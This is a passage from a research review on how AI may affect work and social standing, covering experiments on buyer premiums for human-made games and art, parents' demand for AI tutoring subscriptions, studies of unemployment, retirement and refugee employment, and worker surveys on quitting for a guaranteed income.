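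The penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, which could make comparisons more painful for their colleagues. If a translator sees a colleague's work suddenly improve and doesn't know about the tool, the translator will probably think the colleague has become more skilled. Being outdone by the tool will then feel like losing to a person, which Granulo and colleagues found to be the greater threat to self-worth.

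## Market experiments: human-made goods and the fear of falling behind

Imas predicts that the desire for status will keep people in work. For that to happen, buyers must be willing to pay more for a product because a person made it, an extra amount known as the human-made premium. Researchers can rarely measure this premium in ordinary markets, because human-made and machine-made goods usually differ in quality too, so they have built small markets in which they control what buyers know about the maker.

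### A market for computer games

For *Creative destruction*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran three studies between July and September 2026 with 1,025 Americans. In the first, 296 people designed computer games and then bought one another's. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a falling-block game like Tetris, and had three chances to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. An AI model also designed games on its own by writing one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent, but it could not test or revise the result.

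Buyers tried a game and stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A spinner then picked a price between nothing and $1. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and played the new game. Otherwise the buyer played the plain version for free. This rule gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who values a game at 40 cents might have to pay 50 if they say 60, or miss the chance to play for 30 if they say 20. Designers received the buyer's stated maximum as a bonus.

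Buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateur designers' games, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. The second study recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and in the third study 549 new buyers valued their games. The professionals' games also did worse than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative than either group's, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no set of exceptional human designers whose games beat the AI's best. They suggest that the AI had more ideas. Its instructions ran to 235 words per game, compared with 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs.

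Amateur designers had predicted that an AI game would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

### What the designers would lose

Of the amateurs, 81% were at least moderately proud of their game, and 49% "loved" designing it. They were willing to pay 41 cents on average to do a design task rather than skip it. But that figure includes the money they hoped to earn, and they predicted that their games would fetch 52 cents, so it doesn't show that they would have worked for nothing. There is clearer evidence that they valued their games for more than the money. They would pay an average of 32 cents for a personal link to their game and 36 cents to have it on a website where all participants could find it, though neither would earn them anything.

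National income statistics omit this satisfaction because they record only what buyers pay and what workers earn. Suppose showing a game to others is worth 36 cents to its designer and costs nothing, and an AI then takes over the job. Buyers pay 47 cents instead of 37, so recorded output rises by 10 cents. The designer's pay goes to the AI's owner instead, which doesn't change the total. The designer also loses the 36 cents of satisfaction, but the statistics never included it. If we ignore the designer's effort and the cost of running the AI, people are 26 cents worse off overall, even though the economy appears to have grown.

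Only part of that satisfaction concerns standing, but one result partly separates public from private pride. At a randomly chosen point, two-thirds of the designers watched the AI design a game. Buyers rated the games they made afterwards 0.26 standard deviations more creative. But the designers' pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and the amount they would pay to appear on the public website fell by 0.13. The amount they would pay for a personal link did not change.

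A person who still wants to keep their work but is less keen to show it to strangers may be worried about how others think it compares. That would be expected if the machine threatened their standing. However, the link was also for sharing with friends, and both falls were only just large enough to stand out from chance among the six outcomes that Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

### Whether buyers cared who made the game

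Random assignment also determined which buyers learned whether a person or an AI had designed a game. In the third study, one group received no information about individual games. Another learned who had designed each game and that a human designer would receive the price the buyer stated. A further group also learned who had designed each game, but was told that the stated price would not affect the designer's pay.

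Telling buyers who had designed a game did not detectably reduce the AI's lead, as a premium for human-made games would have done. Across the first and third studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the human designer would get the money also made no detectable difference. Uninformed buyers could not have guessed who designed the games, because they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human games a 58% chance. Informed buyers remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games, so they had not overlooked the label.

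The experiment is good evidence against a large premium, but it can't rule out a modest one. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the true premium could be as high as 7 cents. That is nearly a fifth of the average price of a human game and about enough to cancel the AI's lead.

The experiment is also weak evidence against the argument about status. Playing a game alone for a minute is unlikely to impress anyone. The buyer has nothing to keep or display, and the seller does not promise exclusive access. Someone who believes that rich people will pay for human work to outrank their neighbours would not expect a premium here. The experiment tests whether buyers value a human designer for private reasons, and they seem to value one very little.

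The label may also have weakened any premium. It described human games as the work of a participant "who worked with an AI", so buyers were comparing a person using AI with AI alone. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued art less when its label mentioned AI, even if the AI had only assisted a human artist. A game programmed by hand might have done better, but as more people use AI at work, fewer products will qualify as made without AI. However, the buyers in the first study had just designed games and knew how much effort it took, which should have made them more generous to human designers.

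### Where a human-made premium does appear

Evidence of a premium for human-made work is much easier to find when people don't have to pay it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 73% of 70 students said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared such claims with behaviour. Its 654 American participants read the first part of a short story by the AI model GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the other half learned that an AI had. All then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

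The AI label lowered people's assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. Even the 37% who said they valued human writing more did not offer detectably more for it. The label could still have a small effect on price. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so the lower assessment should have reduced offers by about 1.3 cents, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Abel and Johnson also point out that participants chose in private, and that people might pay extra for human writing in public to signal their values.

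The best evidence for a premium in real bids comes from an experiment on physical art prints that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many, and 21% more for an AI-made print. Imas's explanation is that a work involving AI feels reproducible however few copies exist. This fits the result for computer games, where exclusivity played no part.

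Even so, people can pay for exclusivity without seeking standing. In other experiments, by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. They seem to have enjoyed having what others couldn't have, which makes the product a positional good even though it earned its owner no respect. A better test of the argument that demand for status will preserve human work would let guests or colleagues see the print and know who had made it. A 2021 study by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, which Conlon and Schwardmann cite, gives some reason to expect a larger premium in that setting, because it found that people's preference for human over robotic labour was stronger for products with symbolic value.

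In an online test analysed in *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Participants judged whether each of 50 pictures was the work of a person or an AI, and the result is based on the 9,152 who also judged their favourite. They may have liked it because they thought a person had made it, or taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist.

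The pattern was similar for AI-made pictures. Even among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. At every level of opinion, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. Without trustworthy labels, sellers of AI-made pictures could therefore collect part of any premium for human-made work.

### Parents who fear that their children will fall behind

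The bidders for single prints wanted something that others could not have. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) examined the fear of lacking something that others already have. The researchers asked parents of 13- to 18-year-olds how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to Claude, worth $60, for their child's education.

In the main experiment, 993 American parents each stated a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI tools. One parent in 100 would then receive either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on the price they had stated for the situation closest to reality. The average price rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers, from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%, an increase of more than 60%.

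All the parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. A randomly chosen half also read about a field experiment in which high school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. On average, parents who read this warning expected AI to harm students' thinking skills, while the others expected a benefit. The warning lowered the price parents would pay by only 36 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. But it raised the share who would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, from 44% among the other parents to 57%.

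An invented example shows how parents can pay for something they would rather nobody had. Suppose a child who uses AI loses long-term learning worth 6 points. Being the only user in a class puts the child ahead, which is worth 5 points, and being the only non-user puts the child behind, which is a loss of 10. If nobody in the class uses AI, no parent wants to start, because the lost learning outweighs the gain from getting ahead. If everybody uses it, no parent wants to stop, because the loss from falling behind outweighs the learning regained. Every child is then 6 points worse off than if nobody had started, and nobody is ahead. If the gains and losses change linearly with the share of classmates who use AI, each parent will want to join in once that share passes a fifth.

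Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, parents would buy the subscription even if no other family did, but in a later survey of 200 parents, a majority would not let their child use AI if no classmates used it. If parents acted as they said, a class that had agreed to do without AI might keep to the agreement with little enforcement. Few classes still do without AI, since about 95% of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI tools.

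Parents' explanations suggest that fear of falling behind partly explains their choices. Among 458 parents who let their child use AI but would have preferred that no student could, the most common kind of answer, mentioned by 20%, was social pressure, such as not wanting their child to fall behind.

An alternative explanation is that parents take other families' use as a sign that the product is good. To test this, the researchers told 674 parents, truthfully, that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. The higher figure did not detectably improve parents' opinion of Claude or reduce their support for a ban.

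The size of the effect is less certain. Each parent stated all four prices together, which may have suggested that the prices should differ. The experiments on support for a ban showed each parent only one level of use, so they cannot rule this out. Also, about half of survey takers failed a question about how the payment rule worked and could not continue.

Whether warnings affect demand depends on what else parents read. A second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, left out the sentence about AI's benefits. The same warning then lowered the average price parents offered by $4.22, or about a fifth. Parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI, but the warning made that increase about a third smaller.

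These results don't show that the parents were worried about respect. School marks are positional because universities compare applicants, so even a parent who doesn't care what anyone thinks of the family may fear that a child will miss out on a good degree and a well-paid job. The experiments show that people will pay to protect a relative position even when they would prefer that nobody had to. The job candidates in Frank's example, who buy expensive suits because their rivals have them, are in the same situation, and so are workers who take up AI only because their colleagues have. For those workers too, a lower rank could mean lower pay as well as less respect.

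## Studies of people without paid work: separating income from standing

One way to separate lost standing from lost income is to study people without paid work whose income is protected, or to adjust statistically for the income they lost. If they are still worse off than before, something besides income must explain the remaining difference. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Google DeepMind, collects such evidence on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and people who depend on a spouse's income.

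### What a job provides besides pay

In the 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and their colleagues studied Marienthal, a town near Vienna whose textile plant had closed. Jahoda later listed five things that employment provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in goals larger than one's own, enforced activity, and status and identity. Only the last concerns standing, and only in part, because identity also includes how people see themselves.

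Fryer, whom Chan and colleagues cite, argued instead that unemployment harms people mainly through lack of money, which prevents them from planning their lives. A survey of unemployed Australians partly supported both views. Financial strain predicted well-being better than any of the benefits of work on Jahoda's list. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

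Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, report an estimate by Knabe and Rätzel of what people lose through unemployment besides present and future income. This additional loss was worth about 80% of former income for men and about 55% for women. For a man who used to earn $3,000 a month, it would be worth $2,400 a month on top of his lost pay.

Such conversions depend heavily on how much satisfaction people get from extra income. *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* (Oesch and Lipps, 2013) used surveys that followed the same Germans for up to 27 years. With household income held constant, life satisfaction fell by more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 in the first year of unemployment. Doubling household income raised satisfaction by only about 0.15 points. On those figures, income would have to rise more than tenfold to make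 up for losing a job. Both results suggest a large loss besides income, but the estimates of its value in money differ widely.

Studies of plant closures find that losing a job harms workers. Unhappy people might be more likely to lose their jobs in general, but a closure puts people out of work whether or not they were happy. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, Chan and colleagues report that mortality among workers who lost their jobs in closures was 79% higher in the year of the closure and still 11% higher 20 years later.

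### Life satisfaction and daily mood

To find out which items on Jahoda's list matter, researchers have compared how unemployed people rate their lives with how they feel during the day. A lack of structure, company or activity should make ordinary days less pleasant, while a loss of status, identity or purpose should matter more when people judge their lives as a whole.

In a German study that Hetschko and colleagues describe, more than 1,000 people divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. Life satisfaction averaged 7.1 out of 10 among employed people and 4.4 among unemployed people, but the two groups felt about equally good over the whole day. Although the unemployed felt worse during similar activities, they spent no time at work, which employed people ranked among the least enjoyable parts of their day. *Men at Work*, which uses American time-use surveys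 from 2010 to 2021, also finds that men have fewer positive and more negative feelings at work than elsewhere.

Hetschko and colleagues infer that unemployment hurts mainly through lost status and identity. Their results make it unlikely that people miss the enjoyment of their working hours. But someone judging their life as a whole may also think about money, and Hetschko and colleagues accept that fear of a lower future income could explain part of the difference. Loss of purpose could too. The finding on mood varies between studies. An analysis of one American survey found that unemployed people were sadder over the whole day. An analysis of later years of the same survey found that they were less stressed and less sad, with no difference in happiness.

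### When the unemployed reach retirement age

Retirement provides a better test. Someone who retires after years of unemployment has about as much free time as before, sees the same people and has a similar income. The main change is that others no longer expect them to have a job.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used German survey data from 1984 to 2009 to compare 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment with 2,115 who retired from a job. At retirement, average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 6.12 to 6.47 among the unemployed and stayed at about 7.2 among those who had been working.

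The rise of 0.35 points is about 0.17 standard deviations. That is almost three times the rise Boyce and colleagues estimated for moving from the bottom to the top of the British income ranking when they followed the same people over time, though the comparison is rough.

Money and health explain little of the rise. Unemployed people's incomes grew by an average of 6.2% when they retired, and they became slightly more satisfied with their health. After adjustment for these and other changes, unemployed men with no earlier long spell out of work gained 0.41 points more than similar men who retired from jobs. For women the difference was only 0.03 points, though women who had been unemployed before did gain from retiring. One possible reason is that some unemployed women already had a respected role as homemakers. In a later study of several European countries, homemakers became no more satisfied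 when they reached retirement, which makes sense if nobody had expected them to have a job.

This evidence comes closest so far to meeting the test for a loss of standing. Income hardly changed, people could anticipate their pensions, and they were already out of work, so retiring did not take away a job they enjoyed. However, retirement also ends the cycle of hope and disappointment in looking for work. The analysis adjusts for recent job searches, but someone who has stopped searching may still hope to be offered a job.

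The study also did not measure what anyone else thought of the unemployed. A man who believes he ought to work may be ashamed of being unemployed even if his neighbours think he has a job. Retirement could end his shame without changing their opinion of him. Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to "identity utility", the satisfaction people get from living up to the norms of their social group. Identity utility is broader than standing because it covers private self-respect as well as respect from others.

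A 2011 study concluded that failure to meet the norm to work was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, because unemployed people's life satisfaction seemed to recover fully after they retired. A 2021 chapter by the same authors reports that people who had retired from unemployment were still about half a point less satisfied in the first year of retirement, though this gap shrank over time. The norm therefore seems to explain only part of the loss.

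### When the neighbours are unemployed too

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where more people are unemployed. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested this with seven years of British data. Unemployed people had higher well-being when unemployment was higher in their region, or when their partner or others in their household were also out of work. The pattern was far stronger for men. These results would be surprising if people cared only about income, since high local unemployment makes it harder to find a job and an unemployed partner brings in less money.

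In *Staying Down with the Joneses* (2021), Howley and Knight studied English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people, measuring well-being with a psychological distress questionnaire scored from 0 (worst) to 36 (best). In neighbourhoods where 4% of working-age people were involuntarily out of work, the unemployed scored 1.86 points lower than the employed. Where the figure was 56%, the gap was 0.52 points. Very few neighbourhoods are that deprived. At a more realistic 20%, their estimates imply a gap of about 1.46 points, roughly a fifth smaller than at 4%.

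The gap can narrow because the unemployed feel better or because the employed feel worse. In Howley and Knight's estimates for men and women together, slightly more than half of the narrowing in neighbourhoods with high unemployment comes from employed people feeling worse, although that part of the estimate is imprecise. Among men alone, the unemployed felt better in these neighbourhoods and the employed felt about the same.

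The kinds of jobs people lose could also explain the pattern. Neighbourhoods with little unemployment probably have more managers and professionals, and Oesch and Lipps cite Irish and British research in which unemployment hurt people in these occupations more than it hurt manual workers. Managers and professionals may have suffered more because the work they lost was more interesting, not because they lost more respect.

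Oesch and Lipps found no such pattern in Germany. Their data included 8,310 moves from employment into unemployment. Between 2000 and 2005, unemployment averaged less than 6% in Bavaria and more than 16% in Saxony and in Mecklenburg–West Pomerania, but life satisfaction fell by 10% in all three when people lost their jobs. Unemployed women suffered more where unemployment was high. Poor job prospects might have hidden any benefit from a weaker norm, but adjusting for unemployment in each person's industry did not change the result. Their regions were whole German states, though, and a person in Munich may care what the neighbours think without caring how many people in the rest of Bavaria have jobs.

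Unemployment rates measure disapproval only indirectly. *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2003) uses a more direct measure, the share of voters in Swiss communities who supported cuts to unemployment benefits in a referendum. Where support for cuts was stronger, the gap in life satisfaction between the employed and the unemployed was larger, and the unemployed found jobs sooner. This is better evidence about standing because it measures other people's attitudes, though some voters may have wanted lower taxes and thought no less of the unemployed.

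International comparisons are less consistent. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. Howley and Knight cite a study of 45 countries in which a strong work norm was associated with lower well-being among retirees and disabled men without jobs, but not among the unemployed.

### People who do not need a job

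Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference between contented retirees and unhappy unemployed people. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, but the 20% to 30% who feel they were forced to stop working do much worse. Mothers who stay at home but want a job adjust less well than mothers who work mainly for the money and would prefer to be at home.

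Choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many of the German unemployed did not choose to retire. Those on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Hetschko and colleagues also report that life satisfaction rose more among people whose retirement was outside their control than among the unemployed in general. Retirement made these people more satisfied even though they had no more control over it than over losing their jobs.

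Lottery winners have more choice than most people about whether to work, and between 85% and 89% of those in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study, which is not enough for a young person to retire on, to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, so few of them can have needed their wages. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

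These winners evidently wanted something from work besides pay, but the studies do not show whether it was respect. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if their jobs were psychologically rewarding. They also lived among people who still had to work. A rich person who stops working at 35 might feel out of place there, but might not if everyone else had stopped too.

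In 2001, most Gulf states employed over 60% of the citizens in their workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report greater happiness than private employees, and many young people in the Gulf chose to stay unemployed and wait for a government post rather than take a private job. Their choice suggests that not every job is enough to restore a person's standing. But government jobs also offered higher pay, more security and lighter work, which could explain both the waiting and the happiness.

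Financial dependence can also affect how people feel about their position. Chan and colleagues cite research in which married men were more distressed when they depended entirely on their wives' income than when both partners earned about the same. In Germany, living with a partner made unemployment more painful for men and less painful for women. A partner's income should make unemployment easier for both, so the opposite result for men suggests they felt they were failing as providers.

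### Work or cash in a refugee camp

Unlike these studies, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) controlled who worked, in a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Rohingya refugees cannot legally hold formal jobs there, and limits on their movement make informal work hard to find, so many have little to do.

For a working paper, Hussam and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned men and women aged 18 to 45 to three groups. One group was offered paid work carrying out surveys, another received a weekly cash payment of equal value without having to work, and a control group received neither. The job improved psychological and social well-being substantially more than the cash did. They reported no improvement from the cash alone, even though each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. The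 benefits of the job were concentrated among men.

The refugees seemed to know they valued the work. When the researchers offered those with jobs the chance to keep working temporarily without pay, 66% were willing to give up cash payments to do so. Some may have hoped it would lead to paid work, but they were poor enough that working for nothing was a real sacrifice.

Income cannot explain why the people with jobs did better, because both groups received the same amount of money. The experiment offered jobs at random, so the difference also cannot be due to happier people finding work more easily. It is therefore the best evidence that work has a large value besides pay.

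The study does not show how much of that value came from standing. The job gave the refugees something to do, a reason to get up and a task that mattered to someone, as well as a position that others might respect. The benefit was larger for men, perhaps because they felt more pressure to provide for their families or because women already had more to do at home.

The setting makes the result harder to interpret. Few refugees had formal jobs, and the law barred them from formal work, so being unemployed probably carried little shame. If the job helped participants, its value may have come mostly from activity and purpose. Alternatively, having a job when almost nobody else did may have raised their rank in the camp.

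A further experiment could distinguish these explanations by offering jobs to most adults in some parts of a camp and to only a few in others. If people valued having a rare job, each worker would benefit less where most neighbours also worked. If they valued the activity itself, the number of neighbours who worked would make little difference.

### Idle and rich

The refugees had neither work nor money. Collier considers people who had plenty of money and no need to work, the aristocrats of the 17th and 18th centuries. Her main example is the duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote memoirs of his life at Louis XIV's court at Versailles. He spent much of his life disputing matters such as which families could use a heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. He despised the king partly for raising his illegitimate children to high ceremonial rank. Catherine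 the Great was much more open-minded, but her memoirs describe a similar life at the Russian court, where people constantly watched who was in favour and who had given offence.

Collier argues that this happens when relationships replace work as the main source of identity. Middle-class people can earn dignity by being diligent and useful, but aristocrats had to maintain distinctions of family and class, so any honour given to someone else could threaten their own.

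Society can drop the norm that makes unemployment painful, as it does for pensioners, but no change of attitude could have given every duke at Versailles precedence over the others. If AI made work unnecessary, people might stop looking down on those without jobs but still compete for rank. They might even compete harder, because they would have more time and fewer other ways to earn respect.

The historical evidence is only suggestive. Courtiers obtained land and lucrative positions through their connections, so their intrigues were partly about income. The nobles who wrote about court life were probably more interested in rank than nobles who lived quietly on their estates. People with jobs also compete over titles and offices, and Collier does not measure whether they do so less than aristocrats did.

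Most modern retirees are content without work, but many people regard retirement as a reward for having "paid one's dues", as Chan and colleagues put it. A retired nurse can still earn respect for 40 years of nursing. Someone who never had a job because machines did all the work would have no such record, and might need another way to earn respect.

### Losing work alone or with everyone else

The studies of retirement and of unemployed neighbours suggest that someone who loses a job to AI early, while most others still have theirs, may lose more standing than someone who loses it when everyone does. Chan and colleagues think the norm to work would probably survive if AI displaced only some workers, but might weaken if most people no longer had jobs.

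Even then, the total harm could grow as more people lost work. In Howley and Knight's estimates, a rise in neighbourhood unemployment from 4% to 20% reduces the gap in well-being from 1.86 points to 1.46. But the combined loss per 100 working-age people rises from about 7 points to 29, because five times as many are out of work.

Losing work together may not be easier than losing it alone. The plant closure in Marienthal affected almost everyone in the town, and Jahoda and her colleagues thought unemployment was more devastating for a community when it affected more people. The town also lost its income, so its experience does not show what would happen if people were well provided for. Chan and colleagues report that job loss increases mortality more where local unemployment is high, even though it seems to do less damage to mental well-being there.

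No study covers a rich society in which most adults neither have nor need a job. Even in the most deprived English neighbourhoods, residents know that most people in the country work. Norms may also change slowly, so that people who grew up expecting to work continue to look down on those who don't, including themselves if they have no job.

The jobs that remained could become more prestigious because they were scarce. If one adult in ten had a job, the other nine might feel no shame at being out of work but still envy the one who was needed. They would have lost less respect than today's unemployed, but having a job would be a new rank that most of them could not reach.

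## Workers' own accounts: jobs, respect and politics under automation

Most people whose work AI affects still have a job, so researchers can ask them what they value about it besides pay and what they would accept in exchange for giving it up.

### What workers say they value

For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. People with jobs rated how important various features of work were to them, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them into four groups by what they rated highest. Intrinsic workers, who cared most about purpose, learning and contributing to society, made up 33%. Another 26% were transactional workers, who put pay and benefits first, and 23% were community workers, who put belonging and companionship first. The smallest group,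 at 17%, was status-driven workers, who put "social status or recognition from others" first.

More than 17% of workers care a lot about standing. About 28% rated status or recognition "very important", but many of them rated something else just as highly. Nearly a third of the classified workers had such a tie, and Jacobs classified them by whichever of their high ratings was rarer. Workers who gave top ratings to both purpose and status therefore counted as intrinsic, while those who gave them to both pay and status counted as status-driven.

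The poll also measured status with a single question, and some people may not like to admit that they want recognition. That could be one reason why status-driven workers made up 22% of the Danish group and 27% of the Indian one, but only 10% in Britain and 11% in the United States. The Indian respondents, whom the pollsters reached online, were also mostly graduates in white-collar jobs. Across the four countries, the share varied little with household income, at 19% for both low and high incomes and 15% in between, so concern for status does not seem to be limited to the well paid.

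### The price of leaving a job

Jacobs also asked workers whether they would quit their job in exchange for a guaranteed income, with their benefits preserved. The offer began at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. A slight majority said they would quit for 80% of their salary and about three-quarters for 100%, even though 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. One in five said they would not quit even for 120%.

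The table shows each group's answers and what people said they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose several activities.

| Group | Share of workers | Median price, without those who refused 120% | Median price, with them | Refused 120% | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 80% | 90% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
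| Transactional | 26% | 70% | 80% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Community | 23% | 70% | 80% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 60% | 70% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

Status-driven workers asked for the least, with a median of 60%. That was the lowest answer the question allowed, so some of them would presumably have accepted less. But the median leaves out the 17% who refused every offer. Once Jacobs included these people and adjusted for age, country, income and other characteristics, status-driven workers asked for only about 1.4 percentage points less than transactional workers on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They still asked for at least 6 points less than intrinsic workers. So the survey is good evidence that people who work for recognition are less attached to their jobs than people who love the work, but not that they are less attached than people who work for the money.

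Someone who would quit their job for a low price may still care a lot about status. In Jacobs's model, the price depends on how the job's benefits besides pay compare with what the person expects to have after leaving. Suppose two people care equally about status. Each earns $60,000, enjoys respect at work worth $10,000 a year to them, and values the free time they would gain by quitting at $28,000. One expects no respect after leaving and would quit for $42,000, or 70% of salary. The other expects to earn respect worth $6,000 by starting a business and would quit for $36,000, or 60%.

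These expectations may be correct. Standing could be easier to rebuild elsewhere than purpose, since many occupations bring recognition, but a nurse who loves caring for patients may not find the same satisfaction in another job. More than half of the status-driven workers said they would look for paid work or start a business. Jacobs suggests they see a guaranteed income as a floor that would let them try for something more prestigious. If they also expected to keep the payment while earning a new salary, their answers would be a poor guide to what they would want for a life without work. Under that assumption, someone who gave up a $60,000 job for $36,000 and then found one paying $40,000 would have $76,000.

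Plans for new work can explain only part of the result. After adjustment for other characteristics, 49% of status-driven workers planned to find paid work or start a business, compared with 47% of both intrinsic and community workers. Status-driven workers were also the most confident of finding an equally good job, scoring 0.43 standard deviations above average. But each extra standard deviation of confidence lowered the price by only 0.8 percentage points, so their higher confidence accounts for about a third of a percentage point.

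Alternatively, status-driven workers may misjudge how they would feel. Among people who expected AI to replace their own job, 54% of status-driven workers thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers. Workers this optimistic may underestimate how hard it would be to regain a respected position. They may also have imagined resigning, which can look like success, rather than telling friends that a machine had replaced them.

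The survey question was hypothetical, and people who face the real decision seem more attached to work. Most lottery winners kept working, whereas only a quarter of Jacobs's respondents said they would turn down an offer of full salary to stop working. Many of the prizes were modest, so the comparison is loose, but it gives reason to doubt all the respondents' answers, not just those of status-driven workers.

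Each status-driven worker may be right about their own prospects taken alone, but they can't all be right if AI displaces many people at once. One manager who leaves a company can become a respected consultant, but if ten thousand leave in the same year, most will have to compete with one another for the same clients and a limited number of senior posts.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a lower guaranteed income to leave their jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived likelihood was associated with a decrease of 2.1 percentage points among transactional workers, 2.6 among status-driven workers, 3.4 among intrinsic workers and 4.0 among community workers. The simplest explanation is that a guaranteed income is more attractive to someone whose salary may soon stop, but this does not explain why the association was strongest among people who valued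 purpose or company. Perhaps the prospect of replacement had already made their jobs less satisfying, though Jacobs notes that pessimistic people might both expect to be replaced and settle for less.

### Fears about dignity and fears about pay

Most Americans expect AI to reduce both the number and the quality of jobs, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey that Elon University published in October. Of those surveyed, 83% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 62% expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. And 65% agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

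That last question is the closest to a measure of standing, but it combines dignity with purpose. It is also conditional, so someone could agree without expecting work to become less meaningful. An earlier Elon poll, in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), also asked about purpose, and it didn't mention respect in either of the two statements people had to choose between. In that poll, 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, and the other 36% chose the statement that freedom from routine tasks will help people find more purpose.

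In the October survey, 81% of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their role in their family. The shares were 70% for their sense of meaning and purpose and 64% for their personal identity. The family figure may partly reflect standing, since relatives often respect the person who provides for them, but some workers may have been thinking only of household bills.

Some workers also feel pressure to keep up with others. Among those who used AI language models in their jobs, 30% told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that feeling they must keep up was an extremely or very important reason for using them, while 22% said the same of a possible raise or promotion. These workers resemble the parents who would pay more for an AI subscription when other teenagers had one, though workers may also fear dismissal.

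People worry less about their own jobs than about the labour market in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier but far below the 83% in the Elon survey who expected a net loss of jobs. Actual losses have been smaller still. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3% had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI. So far, more of these workers seem to have gained rank through AI than lost a job to it. The poll could still miss much of the harm to standing, because none of the three figures would include a colleague who was passed over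 for one of those promotions.

Fear of AI alone may make work less rewarding. Yamada (2026), an economist at Keio University in Japan, found that anxiety about AI reduced workers' engagement and their sense that work was meaningful, well before any displacement. Bored workers might worry more about AI, so Yamada used measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI and automation to isolate the effect of the anxiety. That method fails if exposed occupations are less engaging for other reasons, and routine jobs may be both dull and easy to automate. Anxious workers were more likely overall to want to leave their jobs, but those in middle age tended to hold on to theirs. Concern about income could easily explain the exception, since a 50-year-old may have a mortgage and little chance of matching their salary elsewhere.

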